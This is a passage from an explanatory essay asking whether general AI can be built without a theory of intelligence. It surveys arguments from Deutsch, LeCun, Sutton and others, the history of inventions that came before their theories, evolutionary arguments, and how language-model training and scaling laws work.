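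Deutsch would answer that a computer can simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith could accept this in principle, since they are concerned with models that people can actually obtain. Their more doubtful assumption is that a machine needs an accurate model of human beings to match human intelligence. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but their programs can generate a realistic day of Paris weather. Similarly, a machine can give a sensible answer without predicting what any particular person would say next.

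Landgrebe and Smith argued in a 2019 paper that, for mathematical reasons, no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, judges spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to adopt a persona. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. A five-minute chat doesn't test dialogue in its full generality, but the model did better than Landgrebe and Smith's argument would lead anyone to expect.

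### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that thinking may be a form of computation and that general AI is therefore possible in principle. But they set out to prove mathematically that nobody can, in practice, build a human-like machine by training it on examples of human behaviour.

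They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She wants a program that fits into her computer's memory and satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, which she encodes as a string of n bits, so a larger n allows more complex situations.
- A(s) is what her program does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) contains those that a human might show in situation s.
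- |B(s)| / |B| is therefore the chance that a random guess would look human.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat random guessing. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a very low standard. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, so random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she knows that a suitable program exists. She may use any method, including ones not yet invented.

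Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her task is still intractable, meaning the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of n. Increasing n from 50 bits to 100 would multiply the time by four if it grew as n², but by about a quadrillion if it grew as 2ⁿ.

They prove this by contradiction.

1. Imagine a source of data in which each item is a string of bits with a label, 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no small program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss.
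2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara's work in 2022 implies that no efficient method can always tell which of these is true.
3. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone could run it on these data, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh items.
4. If the program beat chance, a small program that predicts every label must exist. If repeated attempts failed, almost certainly none does. This would be an efficient way to tell, which step 2 rules out, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

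They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call current systems "decoys".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the mistake in step 3. Dr Ingenia wanted a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary data, which might come from a code designed to be unbreakable. Human behaviour is much more regular. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. A method could exploit these regularities and still be useless on the data in step 1. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a small program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

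Guerzhoy supports this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label the photographs is intractable. But neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, which is trivial.

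The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design well suited to images. Researchers call this an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Children presumably have one suited to human behaviour, since they learn to talk and act like the people around them within a few years. Their example shows that such learning is possible, but evolution supplied their bias, and engineers may not find an equivalent.

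One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including one that scrambles a message, so human behaviour does contain unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps on the paper, and that the problem becomes artificial if the data leave them out. Whether general AI can come from learning remains an open question, because van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour is unlearnable and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it is learnable.

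Even a successful proof would not have supported premise (2). Dr Ingenia's difficulty comes from the number of possible programs she would have to search, and it would be just as great if she lacked only computing time, not understanding. The proof is also about imitating people. A machine could solve problems across many unfamiliar domains, and so have general intelligence, while using methods no human would.

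### One more idea

Many AI researchers who doubt that present methods will produce general AI make a more modest claim than Deutsch. LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", or large language models (Fortune, 2025). Over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence shared his doubts about scaling. The survey predates the models of 2026, and its respondents were judging current approaches, so their answers are little help in predicting when someone might find a better one.

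LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. Someone carrying a full cup across a crowded room can foresee a collision and avoid it. A system with a good world model could plan the same way, by comparing the predicted results of different actions. LeCun argues that text is a poor source for such a model, and often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models take in from text.

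Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say and do not learn from what happens when they act. In his view, they have no goal in the outside world, so they get no feedback on whether an action succeeded. He expects systems that keep learning from their own experience to overtake language models. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which Sutton wrote with David Silver, describes agents that would learn this way over years.

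Sutton and Deutsch both think language models are on the wrong track, but they disagree completely about what to do instead. Sutton wants machines to learn from rewards, whereas Deutsch writes that a stream of externally imposed rewards and punishments would be "poison" to an AGI. Their agreement about language models is therefore weak evidence for either man's alternative. Sutton has long argued that AI advances through general methods that make use of more computing power, rather than by building in people's beliefs about how minds work. The better learning method he wants would not require anyone to understand what the machines learn.

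There may be more than one gap. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on an Effective Altruism forum, lists six: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Its author says that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong, at least for generalisation, since GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 at on-the-spot reasoning in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. It is more accurate for continual learning, which neither model could do.

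The number of unsolved problems affects how soon general AI could arrive. Suppose that researchers have an 80% chance of solving each of the six problems within ten years, and that success on one doesn't affect the others. Their chance of solving all six is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If a single idea solved three of the problems together, researchers would need only four separate successes, and the chance would rise to 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Nobody knows the real figures, and according to the post, the time each problem will take is hard to predict.

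Some people who see such gaps expect researchers to fill them soon. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks that AI's next hurdle is to pose good questions and that agents still need lasting memory, according to Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026). iFeng (2026) reported in June that he also doubts that models built on text and code alone will reach AGI, because intelligence must include an understanding of the physical world. This is close to LeCun's position. Yet Huxiu's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI within three to five years. Shane Legg, the co-author of the universal intelligence formula and a co-founder of DeepMind, expects the gaps in present models to close in one to three years.

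Hassabis and Legg may be too optimistic, and they work for a company that gains from high expectations. But they can consistently think that an idea is missing and that someone will soon find it. AI companies are mostly content to scale up what they have, but if that stopped working they could all turn to research at once, as a reader stressed in a comment on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. More researchers and computers would make a discovery more likely, though they would help less if the missing idea were as deep as Deutsch thinks.

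### What each view predicts

These views differ in what evidence would count against them.

| View | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Deutsch: a theory must come first | A system trained towards testable objectives chooses a deep scientific problem, solves it and explains its choice, before anyone has a theory of general intelligence |
| Larson: induction does not lead to abduction | A system trained on data regularly finds correct explanations of puzzling evidence that no person had explained |
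| Landgrebe and Smith: no machine can match human intelligence | A machine does an open-ended job, including months of conversation with colleagues, as well as a capable person |
| Van Rooij and colleagues: systems that learn from human data cannot approximate human behaviour | Demanding tests in complex new situations fail to distinguish a trained system's behaviour from a person's |
| LeCun: scaling up language models is not enough | A larger language model, trained only on text, plans well in unfamiliar physical surroundings |
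| Sutton: imitation is not enough | A model that learned only by imitation, and has stopped learning, adapts to a new job as well as a person does |

LeCun's and Sutton's predictions are getting harder to test, because developers rarely just scale up a model that imitates text. They now also train language models on images and video, and use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. If such a system became generally intelligent, Sutton could fairly attribute its intelligence to learning from experience. But the system would contradict Deutsch's view that general AI requires a theory, because developers would have built it without one.

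Continued failure would be harder to interpret. If there were still no general AI in 2040, Deutsch could say that the theory was missing, LeCun could say that nobody had built a good enough world model, and a supporter of scaling could say that the computers were still too small. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look at which abilities had stopped improving and what, if anything, had made them improve again.

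## Have people built powerful technologies before understanding them?

Premise (2), that people cannot soon build what they do not understand, is a claim about technology in general, so we can test it against past inventions. Two AI researchers argued about this history in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google said "Machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that nobody could explain.

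LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He wrote that throughout history "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. He thought this order was natural because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they have practical importance. If he is right, premise (2) is false.

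### Which came first

| Technology | First working version | Main theory behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | Carnot's theory of engines, 1824; thermodynamics, about 1850 |
| Smallpox vaccination | 1796 | Germ theory, from the 1860s |
| Surgical anaesthesia | 1846 | Still debated |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Theory of fission, 1939 |
| Laser | 1960 | Stimulated emission, 1917 |
| Satellite navigation | 1960s | Newton's mechanics, 1687; relativity, 1905 and 1915 |

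Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of an English coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed a piston into the partial vacuum. Natural philosophers already knew about air pressure, but nobody had a sound account of heat. Engineers improved the engine for a century without one. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled its efficiency by changing one part at a time and measuring the result.

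Sadi Carnot then worked out that the largest fraction of heat an engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures it works between. In modern terms, this fraction is 1 − C/H, where H is the temperature of the steam and C that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, it is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Newcomen's engine managed about 1%. Engineers had built and improved the engine without a theory, but they needed one to know how much further it could improve. The newsletter Hyperdimensional compares language models to steam power before thermodynamics.

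Medicine has even clearer cases. Edward Jenner gave a boy cowpox, later exposed him to smallpox, and found that the boy stayed well. Jenner did not know what a virus was. Fifty years later, surgeons in Boston began operating on patients who had breathed ether. Around 1900, researchers noticed that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. The rule is useful, but it has exceptions, and scientists still disagree about how anaesthetics remove consciousness.

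Doctors used chloroform as an anaesthetic for decades before they understood its main danger. They adopted it in 1847, and it occasionally killed healthy patients. They could count the deaths, but they disagreed about whether chloroform stopped the heart or the breathing, and so about what to watch for.

The theory behind the laser came before the device. Albert Einstein worked out that light can prompt an energised atom to give off more light of the same kind. A laser uses this effect to amplify light between two mirrors, and it works only if the light gains more on each trip than it loses. Below that threshold the device just glows, so an inventor who didn't know the theory would have had little sign of being close. The atomic bomb also has a threshold, the critical mass, and its designers had to rely heavily on calculation.

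Satellite navigation depended more on Newton's mechanics than on relativity. A receiver finds its position from the time that signals take to arrive, and nobody could have placed the satellites in the right orbits without Newton's mechanics. Relativity predicts that clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time, so without a correction the distances a receiver measures would soon be useless. Some engineers doubted the prediction, so after launching a test satellite in 1977 they left the correction off for about 20 days and measured the drift, which matched the prediction to within about 1%. They could have found and corrected the drift this way without knowing about relativity.

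A technology often depends on one theory and arrives before another, as two of LeCun's own examples show. Radio preceded information theory, as he says, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves some thirty years before Guglielmo Marconi used them to send messages. Computers preceded most of computer science, but Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

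Premise (2) is therefore false as a general rule, though it holds for some technologies, such as the laser and the bomb. A theory also does not guarantee quick success, since the first working laser came 43 years after Einstein's paper.

### What the Wright brothers knew

The aeroplane is the hardest of LeCun's examples to classify. By 1900 many attempts at flight had failed. The inventor Hiram Maxim had spent $100,000 and given up, and the glider pilots Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher had died in crashes. Wright and Wright (1908) recalled in *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* that the public put believers in flight in the same class as inventors of perpetual motion.

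Orville and Wilbur Wright began by trusting the published data. Designers calculated a wing's lift with a formula:

L = k × S × V² × C

- L is the lift in pounds.
- k is the Smeaton coefficient, the pressure in pounds that a one-mile-an-hour wind puts on a square foot of flat plate facing it. It takes its name from the same John Smeaton who improved the steam engine.
- S is the area of the wing in square feet.
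- V is the speed of the air in miles per hour.
- C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind.

The brothers' 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing. In a 20-mile-an-hour wind, with the accepted k of 0.005 and a C of, say, 0.5, the formula gives 308 pounds of lift. According to NASA, the glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted, which in this example would be about 103 pounds. They concluded from their flights that k was closer to 0.0033. That lowers the prediction to 203 pounds, still about twice the actual lift, so they also suspected that Lilienthal's values for C were wrong.

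The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan that blew air through it at about 25 miles an hour. Balances inside measured the lift and drag of small metal wings. The National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901* says that they tested more than 200 shapes in about two months. They then studied the most promising ones in detail, changing one feature at a time. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* estimates that finding a workable design by building one glider a year might have taken several lifetimes. Lilienthal's figures turned out to be right, but they described a longer, narrower wing than the brothers had been using.

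One result seemed so odd that they nearly rejected it. A square plate got more pressure from the wind at 30 degrees than at 45, contrary to all earlier measurements. To check, they built a weather vane with two flat plates set at 80 degrees to each other. Each plate would meet the wind at 40 degrees if the vane pointed straight into it, but a slight turn would put one plate at 39 degrees and the other at 41. According to their measurements, the plate at 39 degrees would then get more pressure and push the vane further round. As they predicted, the vane kept turning until the plates settled at about 30 and 50 degrees.

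The brothers needed more theory to design their propellers. They had hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but found that after a century of using propellers the engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers could not run a long series of trials, so they spent months arguing about how a propeller works until they could design one by calculation. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or the scientist Samuel Langley had achieved. On 17 December 1903 their aeroplane made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

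They still lacked a theory of how air flows around a wing. The equations for a fluid with friction had existed since the first half of the nineteenth century, but nobody could solve them for a wing. In August 1904, eight months after the first flight, Ludwig Prandtl showed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to the surface, which made useful solutions possible. Physics Today (2005) dates the first serious industrial use of his idea to the late 1920s. Researchers also disagreed about the source of lift. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, German researchers explained it by a circulating component of the airflow, while the British worked more empirically and had a quite different theoretical picture.

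Without the theory, the Wrights could learn only so much from their numbers. As NASA explains, the Smeaton coefficient doesn't account for air density, so it holds at only one altitude. At about 6,700 metres, where the air is half as dense as at sea level, a wing at the same speed and angle produces roughly half the lift. The early aeroplanes flew too low for this to matter.

LeCun is right that the aeroplane preceded modern aerodynamics. But Aaron Altman, in a letter in Aerospace America's *Takeaways from “So you think you know lift?”*, objects to the idea that the Wrights had no working theory. He argues that they succeeded because they found the error in the best theory of their time. Both are right, because the brothers could not explain lift from first principles but could calculate whether a particular machine would fly before they built it.

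AI developers have part of this ability. A scaling law, like the Wrights' tables, is based on measurements and predicts the performance of something larger. But the Wrights also knew that their aeroplane would leave the ground when its lift exceeded its weight. Nobody knows how low a language model's prediction error would have to fall for the model to have general intelligence, or whether any level would be low enough.

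### When trial and error is enough

Rahimi and his co-author wanted something close to what the Wrights did. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that by rigour they meant mainly "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments that explain why a method works, instead of "trying things until they work". They did not ask anyone to slow down. They also complained that developers adjust the design of a network until the usual training method can handle it. A faster training method may then do worse on new data because the design suits the usual method.

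LeCun's most persuasive example came from AI. Researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, he wrote, partly because nobody could prove that training them would converge on a good solution. The networks worked in practice, but researchers preferred methods they could analyse. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

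Neither man's position implies that trial and error always works. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold and could not have succeeded, because no chemical reaction changes one element into another. The technologies that people built without a theory had features that made trial and error easier. Their makers could measure success, such as how much water a pump raised or whether a patient woke during surgery. Trials were easy enough to repeat, at least once the Wrights had replaced full-sized gliders with strips of steel. Partial success was also visible. The builder of a slightly better engine could see that it had improved, whereas the builder of a nearly finished laser would have seen only what looked like a lamp.

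AI research has these features to a large extent. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text and use a computer to check its proofs. They can try an idea on a small model before paying for a large one, much as the Wrights tested small wings. Most improvements show up gradually, but not all. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, for example, so researchers couldn't tell from those scores whether they were getting closer. If Deutsch is right that creativity depends on one undiscovered idea, creating it in a machine may be more like inventing the laser than the steam engine.

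Trial and error is less suited to making AI safe than to making it capable. Cryptography had a similar problem, and Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens the subject before its modern theory to alchemy. Designers could not establish that a cipher was secure by trying and failing to break it, since a cleverer opponent might succeed. German commanders in the Second World War trusted the Enigma machine while the British were reading their messages. Similarly, a test can show that an AI system is able to do something, but good behaviour in every test so far does not show that the system will behave well in a new situation. Trial and error also fails if an accident kills everyone, because nobody is left to learn from it as others could from Lilienthal's fatal crash.

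### What evolution shows

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a theory of it, and some people infer that engineers will succeed too. They treat the human brain as an existence proof, a known case showing that something is possible. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared it to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

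The words "before long" need further support. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, first consider whether people could rerun evolution on computers. They estimate that the world's insects have at most about 10²⁴ neurons, and raise this to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run all these neurons at a billion times their natural speed. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, so the total is 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³, or 10³⁷ operations per second. They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ to allow for simpler and more detailed models.

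The fastest supercomputer Shulman and Bostrom knew of performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. A machine a million times faster would still be too slow by a factor of 10¹⁵ to reach the 10³⁷ needed to simulate evolution. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of it went into other things, such as immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so the calculation can't be used to predict when AI will arrive.

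A looser version of the argument says that producing intelligence cannot be extremely hard if a blind process could do it. But humans could not have observed evolution failing to produce them. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, anyone asking how hard it was would live on a planet where it happened. They therefore could not work out the odds from the fact that it had happened there.

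How much this objection matters depends on an unsettled dispute about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a separate room, numbered from 1. One of these people finds she is in room 7.

- On the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random choice from the people who exist. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance of it if the coin landed tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.
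- The self-indication assumption adds that her existence favours possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely before she sees her room number, and the two effects cancel out, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. But it also has strange results. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. On the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved is almost no evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

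Evolution has produced fairly clever animals several times, which suggests that getting there from a simple nervous system is not extremely hard. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of apes. People could have existed without any of these animals, so the selection effect does not explain their intelligence. However, all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so evolving the first nervous system may have taken extraordinary luck. The later step from a crow's intelligence to a person's may have too.

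If intelligence required a series of hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, the timing of evolution also suggests that there were only a few. On the rare planets where every step happened in time, the chance that the last one came within the first fraction f of the habitable period is fⁿ, where n is the number of steps. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, with perhaps 1.1 billion left before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, so f is about 0.8. The chance of being at least this early is 0.8⁷, or 21%, with seven hard steps, but only about 1% with twenty. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step came in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

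A few hard steps could still make intelligence very rare. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that humans' late arrival is evidence that it is rare, because if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on the self-sampling assumption, the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, so they think it should still make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

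The selection effect does not weaken the existence proof itself, because brains exist no matter how lucky evolution was. Engineers also have an advantage over evolution because they can study working brains and train machines on what people have written.

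## How has AI advanced without a theory of intelligence?

To train a language model, developers need a large amount of human writing, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next word, and a way to find adjustments that would improve its predictions. They don't need to know how the writers thought. The procedure is simple enough to work through by hand for a single number in the model.

### How training works

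A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probabilities depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network. Large models have billions of weights, which start out random.

Imagine a model with just one weight, w, and a collection of texts in which the words "I go to work by" always come before either "train" or "bus". The model gives "train" the probability

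p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

and gives "bus" the rest. Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula turns any number into a probability, which gets closer to 1 as w gets larger. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Prediction: w starts at 0, so the model gives "train" a probability of 0.5.
2. Error: the next word in the text is in fact "train". The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word, so here it is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. A model that was certain of the right word would have an error of 0.
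3. Gradient: this is the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error changes as w changes. For this formula it is p − 1, or −0.5, so a tiny increase in w would reduce the error by half as much.
4. Adjustment: the training program multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and moves w that far in the direction that reduces the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 0.05. The probability of "train" rises to 0.512 and the error falls to 0.668.
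5. Repetition: the program moves on to the next passage and does the same again.

If the next word were always "train", about a hundred rounds would bring its probability to 90%. Suppose instead that the writers take the train 70% of the time. Each "bus" pushes w back down, and w settles near 0.85, where p is 0.7. The average error is then 0.61, and more training cannot reduce it, because nobody can tell from the words "I go to work by" how a particular person travels. A larger model could do better by using earlier sentences, such as a complaint about a crowded platform.

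Real training adjusts every weight at once. A method called backpropagation works backwards from the error through the network's layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find the gradient for each weight in a single pass. The program then changes all the weights slightly and repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

Developers have to understand this procedure well enough to choose a sensible learning rate. With a rate of 50, the first "train" would move w from 0 to 25, and the next "bus" would produce an error of 25. They also need to design a network that learns efficiently, choose good data and keep thousands of chips working together. But nobody has to program in anything about commuting, or even about grammar. In the toy example, w clearly represents how strongly the model favours "train", but one weight in a large network can affect a vast number of predictions, and nobody has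 decided what it is for.

After this stage, developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model might write a hundred solutions to a mathematics problem. A program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the steps from the successful solutions. Here too, developers need a way to recognise a right answer but don't need to know how to find it.

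### From explaining minds to growing them

Early AI researchers had expected to need a much better understanding of intelligence. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while solving logic puzzles, and wrote a program, the General Problem Solver, that followed similar steps. In the 1970s programmers interviewed doctors and turned the doctors' knowledge of infections into several hundred rules.

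Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, said in 2023 that early AI researchers tried to develop a theory of thinking but did not succeed. He said most of their successors no longer try, and instead grow minds without designing them, by training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. Soares expects that anyone who could see in detail how a language model reaches its answers would find a mess of coincidences and hacks.

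Soares therefore agrees with premise (1), that nobody has an adequate theory of intelligence, but he doesn't infer that general AI is far off. He thinks the fastest way to build more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. In his view, people need the theory to make such systems safe.

Some readers objected to Soares's account of AI's history, finding it odd to say that the field became less scientific just when researchers finally had working systems to study. One compared this to saying that aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes. A defender replied that the Wright brothers understood flight far better than anyone understands language models, and that machine learning is more like ancient cookery or medicine. The objection is fair in that many researchers do study trained networks, but it doesn't affect Soares's main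 point, because developers can train a powerful model before anyone has explained the previous one.

Richard Sutton bases his case for general methods that use more computing power, mainly search and learning, on this history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that for 70 years researchers had kept building their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and a rival approach that relied on more computing power overtook these programs.

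Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers had hoped to win by capturing how strong players understand a position, and were dismayed when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, methods that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to a statistical method. General methods later overtook those built on human knowledge in Go and computer vision too. Sutton concluded that developers should build in methods for finding and using patterns rather than the patterns people have already found.

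The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a few days later that this overlooks how much human ingenuity goes into a successful network. For instance, the networks that learned to label photographs could recognise an object anywhere in the picture because their designers knew that an object's position doesn't change what it is, and built that in. Brooks is right that learning systems contain human insights, but the one in his example is about images and doesn't amount to a theory of how anything thinks.

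### What a scaling law predicts

More computing power is useful only if developers spend it well, and they have a formula to help them. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results with the scaling law

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's average error per token, measured as in the train and bus example.
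- N is the number of weights, which researchers also call parameters.
- D is the number of tokens of training text.
- E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because text is never fully predictable. In the toy example, the corresponding figure was 0.61.
- A, B, α and β are numbers chosen to fit the results. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

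At the time, developers were building ever larger models, such as DeepMind's Gopher, without training them on much more text. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size, and trained it on more than four times as much text with similar computing power.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
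| Error due to limited size (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error due to limited data (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted error (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

An error of 1.94 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher. Developers had used a measured pattern to design a better model, although nobody could derive the pattern from a theory.

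In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and found that the formula did not fit them well. They put E at 1.82, A at 482, B at 2,085, α at 0.35 and β at 0.37. The correction raises Chinchilla's predicted error only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97, but it matters more for larger models. The original formula predicts an error of about 1.81 for a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Under the corrected formula, the error of any model of this kind stays above 1.82, whatever its size. Two formulas can therefore make similar predictions for existing models but different predictions about how much further improvement is possible.

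Both versions also assume that every token is new, but developers may run out of good text. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text, but further repetition helps less and less. The formula covers only the first stage of training, so it doesn't describe what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily.

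A bigger limitation is that L measures error, not abilities. Nobody could have worked out from L values of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla which subjects each model would do better in. On a standard exam for language models, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects but worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

A steady fall in error can also produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Someone who knew the accuracy of each step could predict the jump, but the scaling law doesn't provide it.

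### Proofs that no person had found

The most impressive results of this approach are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles several other problems, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn and point in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The models found their proof on 18 October, and by the next day there was also a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October.

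On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that solves the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space whose points all stay inside it, just as every point on a spinning globe's axis stays on the axis. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every operator of a standard type, acting on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, has an invariant subspace other than a single point or the whole space. An internal Anthropic model found one that does not, and Anthropic's researchers and computer proof checkers confirmed the argument.

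Another example is the cycle double cover conjecture, which OpenAI (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The conjecture is that if cutting any one line in a network of points and lines never splits the network in two, then the network has a set of loops that together use each line exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces use each edge twice. The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of it.

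The developers had no theory of mathematical creativity, and the models could not have copied these proofs because nobody had written them before. Mathematics has an unusually clear standard of success, which helped. A developer can let a model fail thousands of times at little expense, and a computer can pick out the attempt that works.

### Games without instructions

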